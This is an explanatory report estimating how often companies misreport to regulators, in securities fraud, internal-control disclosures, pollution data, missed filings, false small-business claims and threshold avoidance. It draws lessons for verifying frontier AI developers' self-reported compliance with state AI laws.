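Enforcement records cannot show how often companies misreport, because they include only the cases that someone found and chose to pursue. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the Texas Law Review, notes that the American government does not measure rates of corporate crime as it does for most other crimes. In an average year from 2001 to 2014, the SEC issued 54 accounting enforcement releases and investors brought about 220 securities class actions. A rise in either number could mean more fraud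 or better policing.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to get around the problem. The firm audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies in 2001, including Enron. When the Enron scandal broke that autumn, suspicion fell on all of Andersen's clients. They had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to check the accounts closely before signing them. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also scrutinized these companies.

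The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so the extra scrutiny that followed could expose these frauds but could not have deterred them.

Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud and *d* the detection probability in normal times. Among companies with other auditors, the share caught is *f* × *d*. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, the share caught there is simply *f*. Dividing the one by the other cancels *f*:

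*d* = share caught among other companies ÷ share caught among former Andersen clients

Suppose that fraud comes to light at 20 of every 1,000 companies with other auditors and at 60 of every 1,000 former Andersen clients. Then *d* is 20 ÷ 60, or one third. With *d* in hand, a caught rate converts into a true rate:

true rate = caught rate ÷ *d*

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate of *d*, the share of frauds that come to light, is 0.332, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. In an average year from 1998 to early 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.39% by 0.332 gives an estimate that 10.2% of large companies were committing fraud, with an interval of 7% to 14%. Out of 1,000 large companies, that is about 102 committing fraud, including 34 whose fraud eventually came to light and 68 whose fraud did not.

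The economists did the calculation for four measures of misconduct. The last two columns of the table show how much the result depends on the detection probability used.

| Measure of misconduct | Cases in the experiment | Detection probability | Caught rate, average year | True rate, using the measure's own probability | True rate, using 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 21 | 0.29 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
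| SEC accounting enforcement releases | 59 | 0.52 | 2.6% | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Restated accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 | 13.5% | 40.0% | 40.6% |
| Securities fraud class actions | 63 | 0.47 | 3.4% | 7.2% | 10.2% |

The headline figure of 10% combines a caught rate from class actions with a detection probability from auditor-exposed fraud and restatements. Dyck and colleagues defend this combination by arguing that new auditors would have missed many frauds outside the accounts. The auction house Sotheby's, for instance, failed to tell investors that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with Christie's. This is a reasonable argument that a detection probability of 0.47 is too high, but it doesn't show that 0.33 is right for such cases. A cautious reader might prefer a range of 7% to 10%.

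The restatement row implies that about 41% of large companies misreport their accounts in an average year, but many of those errors may have been inconsequential, and the economists do not call them all severe. The class actions allege fraud, but the companies settled them, so no court ruled on whether anyone meant to deceive.

### What could bias the estimate

The calculation assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, which it surely did not. About a quarter of those clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. If the scrutiny caught only 80% of the frauds, the true detection probability would be about 0.27 and the share of companies committing fraud nearly 13%. Enron also made investors and auditors more watchful everywhere, which raised the rate at which fraud was caught at the comparison companies and narrowed the gap between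 them and Andersen's former clients. Both errors make fraud look rarer than it was, which is why Dyck and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound.

The estimate is a lower bound only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they had been 25% more prone to fraud, the detection probability would rise to about 0.42 and the true rate would fall to about 8%. Dyck and colleagues looked for such a difference and found none. Andersen's clients did no worse on eight measures of fraud from before the collapse. In 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, their rates of restatement and SEC action were close to everyone else's. The ratio for class actions in those years was 0.63, which fits the assumption less well, but with only 53 cases this could be chance.

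A nervous new auditor might also have insisted on restating accounts that an ordinary auditor would have accepted. That would make hidden misreporting look more common than it was, and the study has no direct test for it.

Some of the estimates are unstable. When Dyck and colleagues left out communications and transport companies, the estimated probability of detection rose from 0.29 to 0.59 for auditor-exposed fraud but barely changed for restatements. In a 2014 draft of the same paper, they had concluded that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. "About a third" is a fair summary of the evidence, but quoting the estimate to two decimal places overstates its precision.

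The data also end just as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was taking effect, so they cannot show whether executive certification reduced fraud. Dyck and colleagues estimate that the act would cover its compliance costs, which they put at $19.9 billion a year, if it cut the share of companies committing fraud by one percentage point.

### Other estimates, older and newer

Most other estimates for American companies are as high or higher. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey in which 169 finance chiefs guessed that 18% of firms manage their earnings to misrepresent performance, and statistical models estimating that 10% to 18% of firms commit fraud or accounting misconduct. Another model estimates that 73% of chief executives manipulate their companies' accounts, with a 6% chance of being detected, but it counts much milder manipulation.

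These models must rely on assumptions about undetected fraud. *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) reports results under two sets of starting assumptions, which give different answers from the same detected cases.

*Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) gives a much lower figure for hidden fraud. It analyses 550 firms in work connected with a revenue authority's inspections, and estimates that the authority missed about 14% of the fraudulent firms (range 3% to 28%), or five or six firms. The model assumes that every fraudulent firm was equally likely to be caught. Clever frauds are probably harder to find, and if so, the model will undercount them. Tax inspectors can also demand a firm's books, so their success rate is a poor guide to that of a regulator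 that mostly reads published reports.

Violations can also take years to emerge. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) reports that, among the Chinese listed companies it studied, half of the violations on the main board stayed hidden for at least two years. Only 2.2% took more than eight years to emerge, so the paper treats a company with eight clean years as honest. But that percentage covers only frauds that regulators eventually announced, not those that never came out.

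### Weaknesses that companies did not admit

All of these studies concern false figures and misleading omissions. Companies must also state under Section 404 whether their own procedures work, and those statements are false more often.

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts to correct errors that could be traced to weak controls. Only 32.4% had disclosed a serious weakness in the reports published with the original figures, and that share fell over time. The rest had declared their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed.

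Larger companies, companies that needed to raise money, and companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work were less likely to report a weakness. Companies that had recently changed their managers or auditors were more likely to report one. This pattern suggests that incentives affected reporting, though some companies may have failed to report weaknesses because their managers did not know that their controls were failing.

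The 32.4% figure comes only from companies whose weak controls had already led to a restatement, so it is not a misreporting rate for all listed companies. Rice and Weber caution that weaknesses that did not lead to a restatement might show a different pattern.

In a follow-up study, Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined whether companies faced consequences for not disclosing weak controls. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* summarises the results. Of 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010, 134 had previously reported serious weaknesses in their controls and 525 had not. When they restated, 314 of those 525 conceded that their controls had been weak. Of the companies that admitted a weakness at some point, 30% did so in time to warn investors, close to the earlier result.

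After a restatement, companies that had disclosed weaknesses were about 6% more likely to face action by the SEC than those that hadn't, 5% to 10% more likely to face a class action, and 15% to 26% more likely to lose a top executive. After allowing for the size and length of the misstatement and the stock market's reaction, the researchers still found no sign that companies were punished for staying silent, even in cases with evidence of deliberate misreporting. Their explanation is that a company that has disclosed a weakness can hardly claim later that it didn't know. The companies that disclosed may also have had worse problems in ways the data missed, but the pattern still gives companies a reason to stay silent.

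Auditor attestation seems to make false disclosures somewhat less common. Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) found that companies whose managers alone had vouched for their internal controls later restated their financial statements 46% more often than companies whose auditors had also attested to the controls. Company size may explain part of that gap, because the companies without an auditor's attestation were mostly small.

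### Misconduct in companies' own files

Soltes (2019), in *The frequency of corporate misconduct*, looked for hidden misconduct in the confidential records of internal investigations at three large multinationals, which had an average of about 96,000 employees each. In 2017 the companies confirmed an average of 128 cases of misconduct each, including 18 of bribery and 16 of fraud in accounting or financial reporting. The broadest public database of violations listed an average of two per company. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* quotes his figures at length.

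The ratio of 64 to 1 is less damning than it sounds because it compares counts of different things. The internal files cover many kinds of wrongdoing by individual employees, at a rate of about one confirmed case for every 750 people, and most of it need not have made a public filing false. Three volunteers are also a tiny sample. Soltes checked their figures against data from the largest operator of corporate hotlines, which implied about 124 confirmed cases a year for a company of that size. The figures match less closely than they appear to, because the hotline figure excludes cases that employees raised with a manager or the legal department.

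The study shows that a large company can know a great deal about its own failings that regulators don't. A company with 96,000 employees that says it followed all its policies last year is almost certainly wrong, and its own files would prove it. California's AI law forbids only "materially" false statements about a framework, so whether a false claim of compliance breaks the law will depend largely on which lapses count as material.

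### From accounts to safety frameworks

When a developer says it complies with its own frontier AI framework, it is making a statement about its conduct. The closest equivalent in securities law is the section 404 report on controls, so Rice and Weber's finding is more relevant here than the estimate that 10% of large companies commit fraud. The likely failure is that a company says its procedures are sound, nobody is in a position to disagree, and the weakness is discovered only after something has gone wrong.

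Frontier AI developers may also have an incentive to keep quiet. A developer that admits breaking its framework gives the Attorney General evidence for a case against it, whereas if it reports full compliance, it can rely on the good-faith exception.

These percentages can't be applied to frontier AI disclosures. Accountants work to common standards that their clients did not write, whereas an AI developer writes its own framework. An auditor can confirm a bank balance with the bank and a sale with the customer, but no outside party has a matching record of whether a developer's staff weighed the evidence properly before judging a model safe to release. Rice, Weber and Wu concede that internal controls are hard to police because judging them takes so much discretion. Claims about catastrophic risk require far more discretion to judge than internal controls do.

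False accounts also tend to come to light eventually, because invented revenue never turns into cash. A developer, by contrast, could underestimate the chance of a disaster by a factor of ten and see nothing happen for years, just as if the estimate had been right. Investors, short sellers and class-action lawyers can all make money by exposing false accounts, but SB 53 offers outsiders no such reward. If two thirds of frauds go unnoticed in financial reporting, where they are easier to detect, false safety claims probably won't be discovered more often.

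The SEC has roughly one reviewer for every 25 companies. A state would have so few AI developers to watch that it could have far more reviewers per company. But with so few developers, an estimate like Dyck and colleagues' would be impossible, because a single extra case would greatly change the result.

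## How accurate are companies' reports of their own pollution?

Outsiders can sometimes measure a company's pollution without its permission, which they can't do with its accounts, because pollution leaves the premises. But there is no reliable misreporting rate for American pollution reports as a whole. The clearest measured gap is in methane from oil and gas, where aerial surveys have found three to four times as much as official estimates. Much of that gap comes from poor estimation methods rather than lying.

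### Reports on wastewater

A factory or sewage works that pipes waste into a river needs a permit under the Clean Water Act, which typically limits how much of each pollutant it may discharge. The operator samples its own wastewater and sends the results to the state in a discharge monitoring report, so an operator that exceeds its limit must report its own violation. The state passes the results to a national database, where software flags any figure above the permit limit. About 60,000 facilities file these reports, according to *Clean Water Act* (2021), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO. EPA guidance generally recommends a full inspection of major facilities every two years and an inspection of the rest every five years, so regulators depend on the reports in between.

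The EPA calculated that 29.4% of facilities with individual permits were in "significant noncompliance" at some point in fiscal year 2018. It first calculated 24%, but raised the figure after finding serious errors in the data. The corrected figure still counts missing reports as well as pollution, and a missing report is the most common reason for a facility to be included. Some of these facilities had filed on time, but the state forwarded their data with a code that the national database rejected.

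In February 2021 the database held usable limits and results for about 71% of the facilities that had to report. The share with successfully transmitted results ranged from 5% in Wisconsin to 99% in Florida. In Minnesota the permit limits were missing for 51% of facilities, so the software had nothing to compare their results with. The EPA also checked the inspection and enforcement records that states submit, and only two of the 17 states it had reviewed met its expectations. It hadn't drawn random samples of each state's files, so the reviews don't measure how accurate any one state's records were overall.

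These reviews mostly checked whether data had arrived and been transferred correctly. GAO found that the EPA had no plan for estimating how accurate the discharge figures were and recommended that it make one, suggesting a random sample of records. That would catch typing and transfer errors, but to catch an operator that wrote down a false figure, somebody else has to sample the same discharge, much as researchers did with factory chimneys in India. Beiglou, Gibbs and colleagues (2017) note in *Applicability of Benford's Law to Compliance Assessment* that agencies have expressed concern about fraud in these reports and suggested that they are unlikely to detect it.

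### The Toxics Release Inventory

More than 21,000 industrial facilities also tell the EPA each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release into air, water and land. The agency publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. The inventory sets no limit on releases and relies on publicity to discourage them.

The law behind the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) does not require facilities to measure their pollution. EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process* explains that a facility that doesn't already have suitable measurements must make "reasonable estimates". Many use an emission factor, the average release for a given amount of production. A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes with a factor of 0.2 pounds per tonne reports 2,000 pounds, even if it actually released more or less.

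EPA staff query figures that look odd, such as a sudden large change or the same quantity several years in a row. They also compare the inventory with other records, including discharge monitoring reports. EPA's *TRI Connections* reports almost 2,000 potential errors in the 2023 data, about 40% of them found through those comparisons. Facilities responded with about 1,000 revisions or late reports. But EPA staff working from a desk, like the SEC's reviewers, will struggle to spot a wrong figure that looks plausible.

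Regulators can also accept a wrong figure that looks absurd. A Boeing aircraft-parts plant in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. The figures were wrong because Boeing had counted the chromium in the materials it bought without subtracting what stayed on the planes or in its pollution controls. EPA staff had asked about the figures, and the plant had told them the data were accurate. One form of chromium causes cancer, and reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, thought they had found a serious hazard that everyone had missed. Oregon's own regulators had much lower figures, because they make companies show their calculations and then check them.

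The reporters then tried to contact the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the highest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% said they had found errors, many of them trivial, such as a number in the wrong box. That percentage is not a misreporting rate for the whole inventory, because facilities with the most alarming figures are more likely to have overstated their releases. Companies also have more reason to tell a journalist about an overstatement than about an understatement.

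### Did the air get cleaner?

Reported air emissions in the inventory fell by 48% during the 1990s. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the readings did not always show the large reported drops. The comparison covered 12 chemicals, more than 5,000 monitors, and plants up to 50 kilometres from a monitor, according to Long, Stretesky and colleagues (2023) in *Validity and Self-Reported Data*.

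This is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that any particular plant misreported. A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic, businesses too small to report, and sources upwind. If that pollution holds steady, a real cut at the plant will show up as a smaller percentage drop at the monitor. A plant can also lower its reported figure by switching to a different estimation method, without changing its emissions or lying.

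### Looking for odd digits

De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the reported numbers themselves, using Benford's law. In many collections of numbers that span a wide range, the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. The expected share for a first digit *d* is:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

For example, a quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate has to double to get from 100 to 200 but needs to grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer on numbers that begin with 1 than on numbers that begin with 9.

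Suppose a regulator receives 200 reports of releases of some chemical. The last row of the table is invented.

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Expected reports | 60 | 35 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Actual reports | 40 | 30 | 22 | 20 | 38 | 16 | 13 | 11 | 10 |

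There are far too many fives and too few ones. A standard test squares the difference between each actual and expected count, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. The total here is about 40, and chance alone would produce a total above 15.5 only one time in 20.

Honestly reported numbers don't always follow Benford's law, so De Marchi and Hamilton expected plants' reports on a chemical to follow it where the first digits of the monitor readings became steadily rarer from 1 to 9. The readings for lead and nitric acid had this pattern, but the plants' reports did not. The researchers concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

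Inaccurate reports aren't necessarily dishonest, however. People tend to round their estimates, so staff who write 50 or 500 when they aren't sure would produce a surplus of fives. The reporting form can have the same effect, because for most chemicals a facility may report a small release as a range, which the EPA's database converts to a midpoint such as 5 or 250 pounds.

The test also misses the simplest way to cheat, which is to scale down the true figures. If every plant halved its figure, the results would still follow Benford's law, just as they would if every plant switched from pounds to kilograms. Reported quantities across the whole inventory fit the law fairly well, which is evidence against widespread invention of numbers but little evidence about whether the numbers are too low. Digit tests are more useful for helping regulators decide where to investigate, or for detecting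 changes in reporting. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used one to argue that lead reports became more accurate after the EPA changed its rules for them in 2001.

A digit test would be almost useless for frontier AI because it needs hundreds of comparable numbers, and there are only a few developers, who report mostly in prose.

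### Methane reported and methane measured

Methane, the main component of natural gas and a potent greenhouse gas, escapes from wells, tanks, compressors and pipelines. The EPA relies heavily on data from operators for its national inventory, and estimates much of the leakage by multiplying equipment counts by average leak rates.

Aircraft can now detect methane plumes directly. A 2024 study combined about a million aerial measurements of individual sites from 15 campaigns, covering six regions that produce 52% of American onshore oil and 29% of American gas. It used simulations to estimate leaks too small for the aircraft to detect. The regions lost between 0.75% and 9.63% of the gas they produced. The average was nearly 3%, roughly three times the rate in the government's inventory. Later that year EDF, an environmental group that campaigns on methane, reported from its own flights that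 oil and gas emissions, excluding coal mines and other sources outside the industry, were over four times the EPA's estimate. The two surveys covered different areas, so EDF's higher figure is not a sign that leaks are getting worse.

A formula can produce a gap of this size without anyone cheating. Imagine 1,000 well sites, of which 990 leak 1 kilogram of methane an hour and 10 have a fault, such as an open hatch, and leak 200. The true total is 2,990 kilograms an hour. Engineers who visit 30 random sites to estimate the average leak have about a 74% chance of missing all ten faulty ones. If they do, they set the leak rate at 1 kilogram an hour per site, every operator applies it correctly, and the inventory shows 1,000 kilograms an hour, about a third of the true total.

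Real leaks are about that lopsided. In 11 of the 15 campaigns, fewer than 2% of well sites produced at least half of all well-site emissions. The problem extends beyond methane. In 2006 the EPA's inspector general concluded that emission factors had significantly underestimated pollution from several industries, as ProPublica reported.

This evidence doesn't show that every operator was honest, because surveys that measure gas can't show what anyone knew. Operators also have little reason to search for leaks that the formula allows them to ignore, and a convenient method can last a long time when the people best placed to correct it benefit from it.

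### Cleaner air on measuring days

An accurate measurement can still mislead if companies pollute less while it is being taken. American counties must keep particulate pollution, or fine dust, below a national limit. A county that exceeds the limit faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal highway money. Many official monitors were run only every sixth day to save money, on dates the EPA published in advance.

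Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near monitors that run one day in six. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the limit, and almost disappeared after a period of clean air. There was no gap at sites with daily monitoring, and the gap disappeared when a monitor closed. The monitoring schedule seems to be the only plausible cause, since neither weather nor traffic follows a six-day cycle.

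The average effect is small, about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The satellite measured the whole column of air, at about 10:30 in the morning, so the percentages don't translate directly into what people breathed. The study doesn't identify particular factories that cut back, though large gaps were more common where wood-products manufacturers were concentrated. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less on days when the monitors were running. By Zou's cost figures, running the roughly 600 intermittent sites every day would have cost about $12 million more a year.

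Officials can also leave a monitor off on a day when the air is bad. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou checked whether monitors tended to miss days when local governments had forecast poor air. One monitor in Jersey City took samples 33% less often on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas.

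The AI laws' quarterly summaries of risk from internal use could have the same weakness. If staff know when the assessment will take place, they can tighten access controls or postpone a risky experiment that week, and the summary will be accurate for that week but unrepresentative of the quarter.

### Which errors a ban on false statements reaches

A company may report a wrong figure because it lied, made a careless mistake or correctly followed a bad method. The law deals most clearly with lies, though they may be hard to prove. The Clean Water Act makes it a crime to knowingly falsify a report or tamper with a monitoring device, and the AI laws' ban on materially false statements would plainly cover a developer that invented a reassuring test result.

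Boeing was careless with its chromium figures. The good-faith exception in the AI laws protects only reasonable statements, so a developer that made a similarly careless mistake about a catastrophic risk could be liable even if it believed what it wrote. But the state would first have to notice the mistake and show that it was material and unreasonable.

An oil company that correctly applied the official leak rate generally doesn't violate a ban on false statements, because it told the truth about its calculation. An AI developer is in much the same position if its tests miss a dangerous capability and it honestly reports that they found none. If the developer knew its tests were likely to miss the capability and didn't say so, its report might count as misleading, but the state would probably need internal documents or a witness to prove it. The oil company used a published formula, which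 researchers could check against air measurements, whereas a frontier developer chooses its own tests.

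## Do companies admit that a rule covers them?

In the early years of the Toxics Release Inventory, at least a third of the factories required to report their pollution never did, which left regulators and researchers with no figures to check for those factories. Companies also failed to send more than half of the workplace injury summaries they owed. Both are close precedents for the AI laws, because in each case companies determined for themselves whether they had to file, as AI developers will determine whether the laws cover them.

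A company can also escape a rule by arranging its affairs, lawfully or not, to stay just below the size at which the rule applies. This is called threshold avoidance. Many companies that fail to file seem not to know about the rule, whereas threshold avoidance takes planning, so a company with good lawyers is more likely to avoid the threshold than to fail to file.

### Factories that never filed

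A manufacturer must report to the inventory if it has at least 10 full-time employees and makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. It has to add up its own purchases to find out whether it must report.

In testimony to a Senate subcommittee for GAO, Congress's audit agency, Peach (1991, *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program*) estimated from 39 states' data that at least 36% of the facilities that had to report for 1988 did not. Some states put their own rate well over 50%. The EPA and the states estimated that at least 10,000 facilities were failing to report, but by March 1990 the EPA's regional offices had identified only 403, or about 4% at most. The offices had issued 209 civil complaints and resolved 68. The act that required the reports also gave the EPA no explicit power to inspect facilities, so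 the agency had to use its inspection powers under other environmental laws.

Peach concluded that many facilities "are unaware of, or are ignoring" the requirement. In *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, Brehm and Hamilton (1996) used data on Minnesota facilities in 1991 to try to find out whether ignorance or evasion explained the violations. A violation appears in official records only if the law covers a facility, the facility fails to report and the regulator notices. Brehm and Hamilton estimated all three together in a statistical model to avoid counting undetected violators as compliant.

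"Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting: Are Violators Ignorant, or Evasive, of the Law?" found that characteristics linked to ignorance of the rule explained violations better than characteristics linked to evasion. Violators tended to be small facilities that released or transferred small amounts of toxic chemicals. This evidence is indirect because the model uses the kind of facility as a proxy for what its managers knew. Managers of a small factory may not know about a rule, but they may also know about it and expect that nobody will check. Ignorance is still the more plausible explanation for a facility with little pollution to hide.

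*Regulatory Traffic Jams* (Ruhl, Salzman and Song, 2002) cites a source that describes Brehm and Hamilton's compliance rate as similar to the 75% another study found among paper mills. That would mean roughly a quarter of the Minnesota facilities were in violation, a smaller share than Peach estimated nationally for three years earlier. The two figures cover different places and come from different methods, so they don't show that compliance improved.

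Some facilities knew about the inventory but got their status wrong. EPA regional officials told GAO that a chemical's trade name can differ from its generic name, so companies sometimes wrongly concluded that the rule didn't cover the chemicals they used. Others couldn't get accurate information from suppliers about what was in the products they bought.

### Missing injury summaries

Since 2017 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, has required many employers to send it yearly totals of injuries, illnesses and deaths at each workplace. The rule covers most workplaces with 250 or more employees, and those with 20 to 249 in certain industries, such as manufacturing and nursing care.

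GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) used census data to estimate how many workplaces had to file summaries with OSHA, then counted the summaries OSHA had received. For 2016, employers filed for 159,000 of the 451,000 covered workplaces, or 35%. The share rose to 42% for 2017 and 46% for 2018.

GAO warns that its estimate can't establish whether any employer broke the law. The census counts employees in one week of March, whereas the rule uses the highest number at any point in the year, so the estimate probably misses some covered workplaces. On the other hand, GAO left out about 90,000 summaries over the three years for technical reasons, such as a missing industry code. Even if all of those summaries came from covered workplaces, employers would still have filed for slightly less than half of the covered workplaces in the estimate.

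According to OSHA officials, some employers who failed to file didn't know about the rule, some wrongly believed it didn't cover them, some had technical trouble, and some didn't want to file. The officials couldn't say how common each reason was. But they said about a quarter of the summaries they received came from workplaces that didn't have to file, even though the online form notifies employers who fall outside the rule. Those employers gained nothing by filing, so their mistakes are good evidence that many employers couldn't tell whether the rule covered them.

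An employer with a bad record could also lower its chance of inspection by deliberately not filing, because OSHA uses the summaries to choose dangerous workplaces to inspect. OSHA compared its own records with a commercial database of businesses and identified almost 239,000 suspected non-filers, but it could afford to send reminder postcards to only about one in eight. To counter the incentive not to file, it added suspected non-filers to its inspection list for 2019, but only 750 of them. From December 2017 to September 2019, it issued 255 citations for failure to file.

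### Companies that falsely claimed to be small

The government reserves some federal contracts for small businesses, so companies can gain by declaring themselves small. A company generally certifies its own size in an online register. The limit is either a number of employees or average annual receipts, depending on the industry, and affiliates count toward it. A company that falsely claims to be small makes the same kind of false statement as an AI developer that understates its revenue.

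A 2004 study by Eagle Eye Publishers for the Small Business Administration (SBA) found that 44 of the 1,000 companies that received the most small-business contract money in 2002 were not small. Those 44 had received about $2 billion. The study looked only at the biggest recipients, which are the most likely to have outgrown small-business status, so 4.4% is a poor estimate for small contractors in general. Not all 44 lied, because a company's certification can become out of date if it grows or is bought by a larger company during a long contract. Since 2007 the SBA has required contractors to certify their size again after a merger and periodically during long contracts.

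The record was much worse with contracts reserved for small firms owned and controlled by veterans with service-related disabilities. GAO investigators reported in 2009 on ten firms that had obtained about $100 million in these contracts through fraud or abuse. In one case, a man who worked full time at an Air Force base set up a firm that won a $900,000 furniture contract. He passed the contract to a company where his wife worked, which passed it to the manufacturer that did the work.

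Investigators choose such cases because they look bad, so the cases can't show how often firms misreport. In 2011, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reviewed a statistical sample of 42 firms holding contracts that the department had reserved for veteran-owned businesses. It judged 32 of them, or 76%, ineligible for the programme or for the contract they had won. With only 42 firms, the margin of error is more than ten percentage points either way. The figure also combines false claims of ownership or control with cases in which an eligible veteran handed too much of the work to another company. Even so, it is one of the few misreporting rates for a self-declared status that comes from a sample rather than from tips.

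Congress had already told the Department of Veterans Affairs to verify firms before giving them the contracts it reserved for veteran-owned businesses, but other agencies still let firms certify themselves. In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed 29 contractors and found that 16 of them, with contracts worth more than $800 million, didn't appear to qualify. Congress ended self-certification for these reserved contracts across the government in a defence law that took effect in January 2021. The Small Business Administration took over verification in January 2023, and firms that had certified themselves had until the end of that year to apply. A later law extended the change to subcontracts and to the contracts that agencies count towards their veteran-owned targets.

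Congress could replace self-certification here because the government already held some of the evidence. The Department of Veterans Affairs has records of who served and who has a disability, and an official can read a firm's ownership agreements. No state agency has comparable records of how an AI model was trained. Contractors also have a strong reason to get verified, because they can't compete for the reserved contracts otherwise, while a developer that believes the AI laws don't apply to it gains nothing by asking a state to confirm that.

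### Food ingredients that nobody told the regulator about

A company that wants to put a new additive in food must normally get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1958 Congress exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, a status known as GRAS. Legislators had familiar ingredients such as salt and vinegar in mind, but the exemption also covers new substances. A company may decide for itself that a substance qualifies, and it can choose whether to send the FDA a notice explaining why. A federal court upheld this voluntary system in 2021.

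The FDA can't count the companies that have decided they fall outside the main duties, and the same is true of the regulator under California's AI law. Researchers led by Thomas Neltner estimated in 2011 that companies had made about 1,000 such decisions without telling the FDA. The estimate was rough because there was no list to check it against.

Those unreported decisions weren't necessarily wrong, but they may well have been worse than the reported ones, because companies with weaker evidence had less reason to send the FDA a notice. Even among the notices that companies did send, about one in five ended in rejection or withdrawal, according to a 2014 report by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wants stricter rules. A company that withdrew its notice after the FDA raised doubts could still legally sell the ingredient if it remained convinced that the ingredient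 was safe.

In 2022 several hundred people reported falling ill, and more than 130 went to hospital, after eating a lentil product made by Daily Harvest. The company identified the likely cause as tara flour, a little-used ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA had never evaluated tara flour for use in food. In May 2024, almost two years after the illnesses, it concluded that the ingredient didn't meet the GRAS standard. The FDA learned that someone had applied the GRAS exemption to tara flour only because people got sick quickly and could connect their illness with one meal. An ingredient that slightly raised the risk of cancer would have been far harder to trace.

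In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore ending the practice. The agency drafted a proposed rule to make notices compulsory and sent it to the White House for review that December. At the start of 2026 the proposal was still under review and notices were voluntary. Some food lawyers doubt that the FDA can require notices without a new act of Congress.

### How researchers detect threshold avoidance

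A company that stays below a threshold to avoid a rule may have broken no law, and its files may contain nothing false. Researchers can still detect this behaviour across many companies because it causes bunching, an unusually large number of companies just below the threshold.

Suppose merging companies must notify the competition authorities if their deal is worth more than $100 million. Large deals are rarer than small ones, so the number of deals should fall smoothly as the value rises. A researcher fits a curve to the deals well away from the threshold and uses it to predict how many deals there should be near the threshold. The figures below are invented.

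| Deal value ($ million) | 80–85 | 85–90 | 90–95 | 95–100 | 100–105 | 105–110 | 110–115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deals | 58 | 54 | 50 | 46 | 42 | 38 | 34 |
| Actual deals | 57 | 55 | 50 | 64 | 27 | 35 | 34 |

Just below $100 million, there are 64 deals where 46 were expected, an excess of 18, or 39%. The next two columns have 18 fewer deals than expected, which suggests that those deals moved from above the line to below it. Chance alone would produce an excess at least this large less than one time in a hundred.

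The test can't show which 18 deals moved and which 46 would have been there anyway. It also can't show whether the parties agreed a lower price or disguised a higher one. People like round numbers, so some bunching at $100 million might have nothing to do with the law. A threshold that changes every year, as the American merger threshold does, helps separate these causes, because bunching caused by the law should move with it.

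### Mergers, share values and chemicals

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more American mergers than expected just below the values that trigger antitrust review. According to an earlier summary of the research, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), buyers in these deals paid smaller premiums over the target's existing value, and the payment terms left more discretion over the deal's official value. For example, if part of the price depends on future sales, the parties can choose a low forecast when calculating the deal's value.

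After these acquisitions, the buyers and their competitors had higher share values, profit margins and product prices, as one would expect if the deals had reduced competition. This suggests that companies were hiding mergers the authorities would have wanted to examine.

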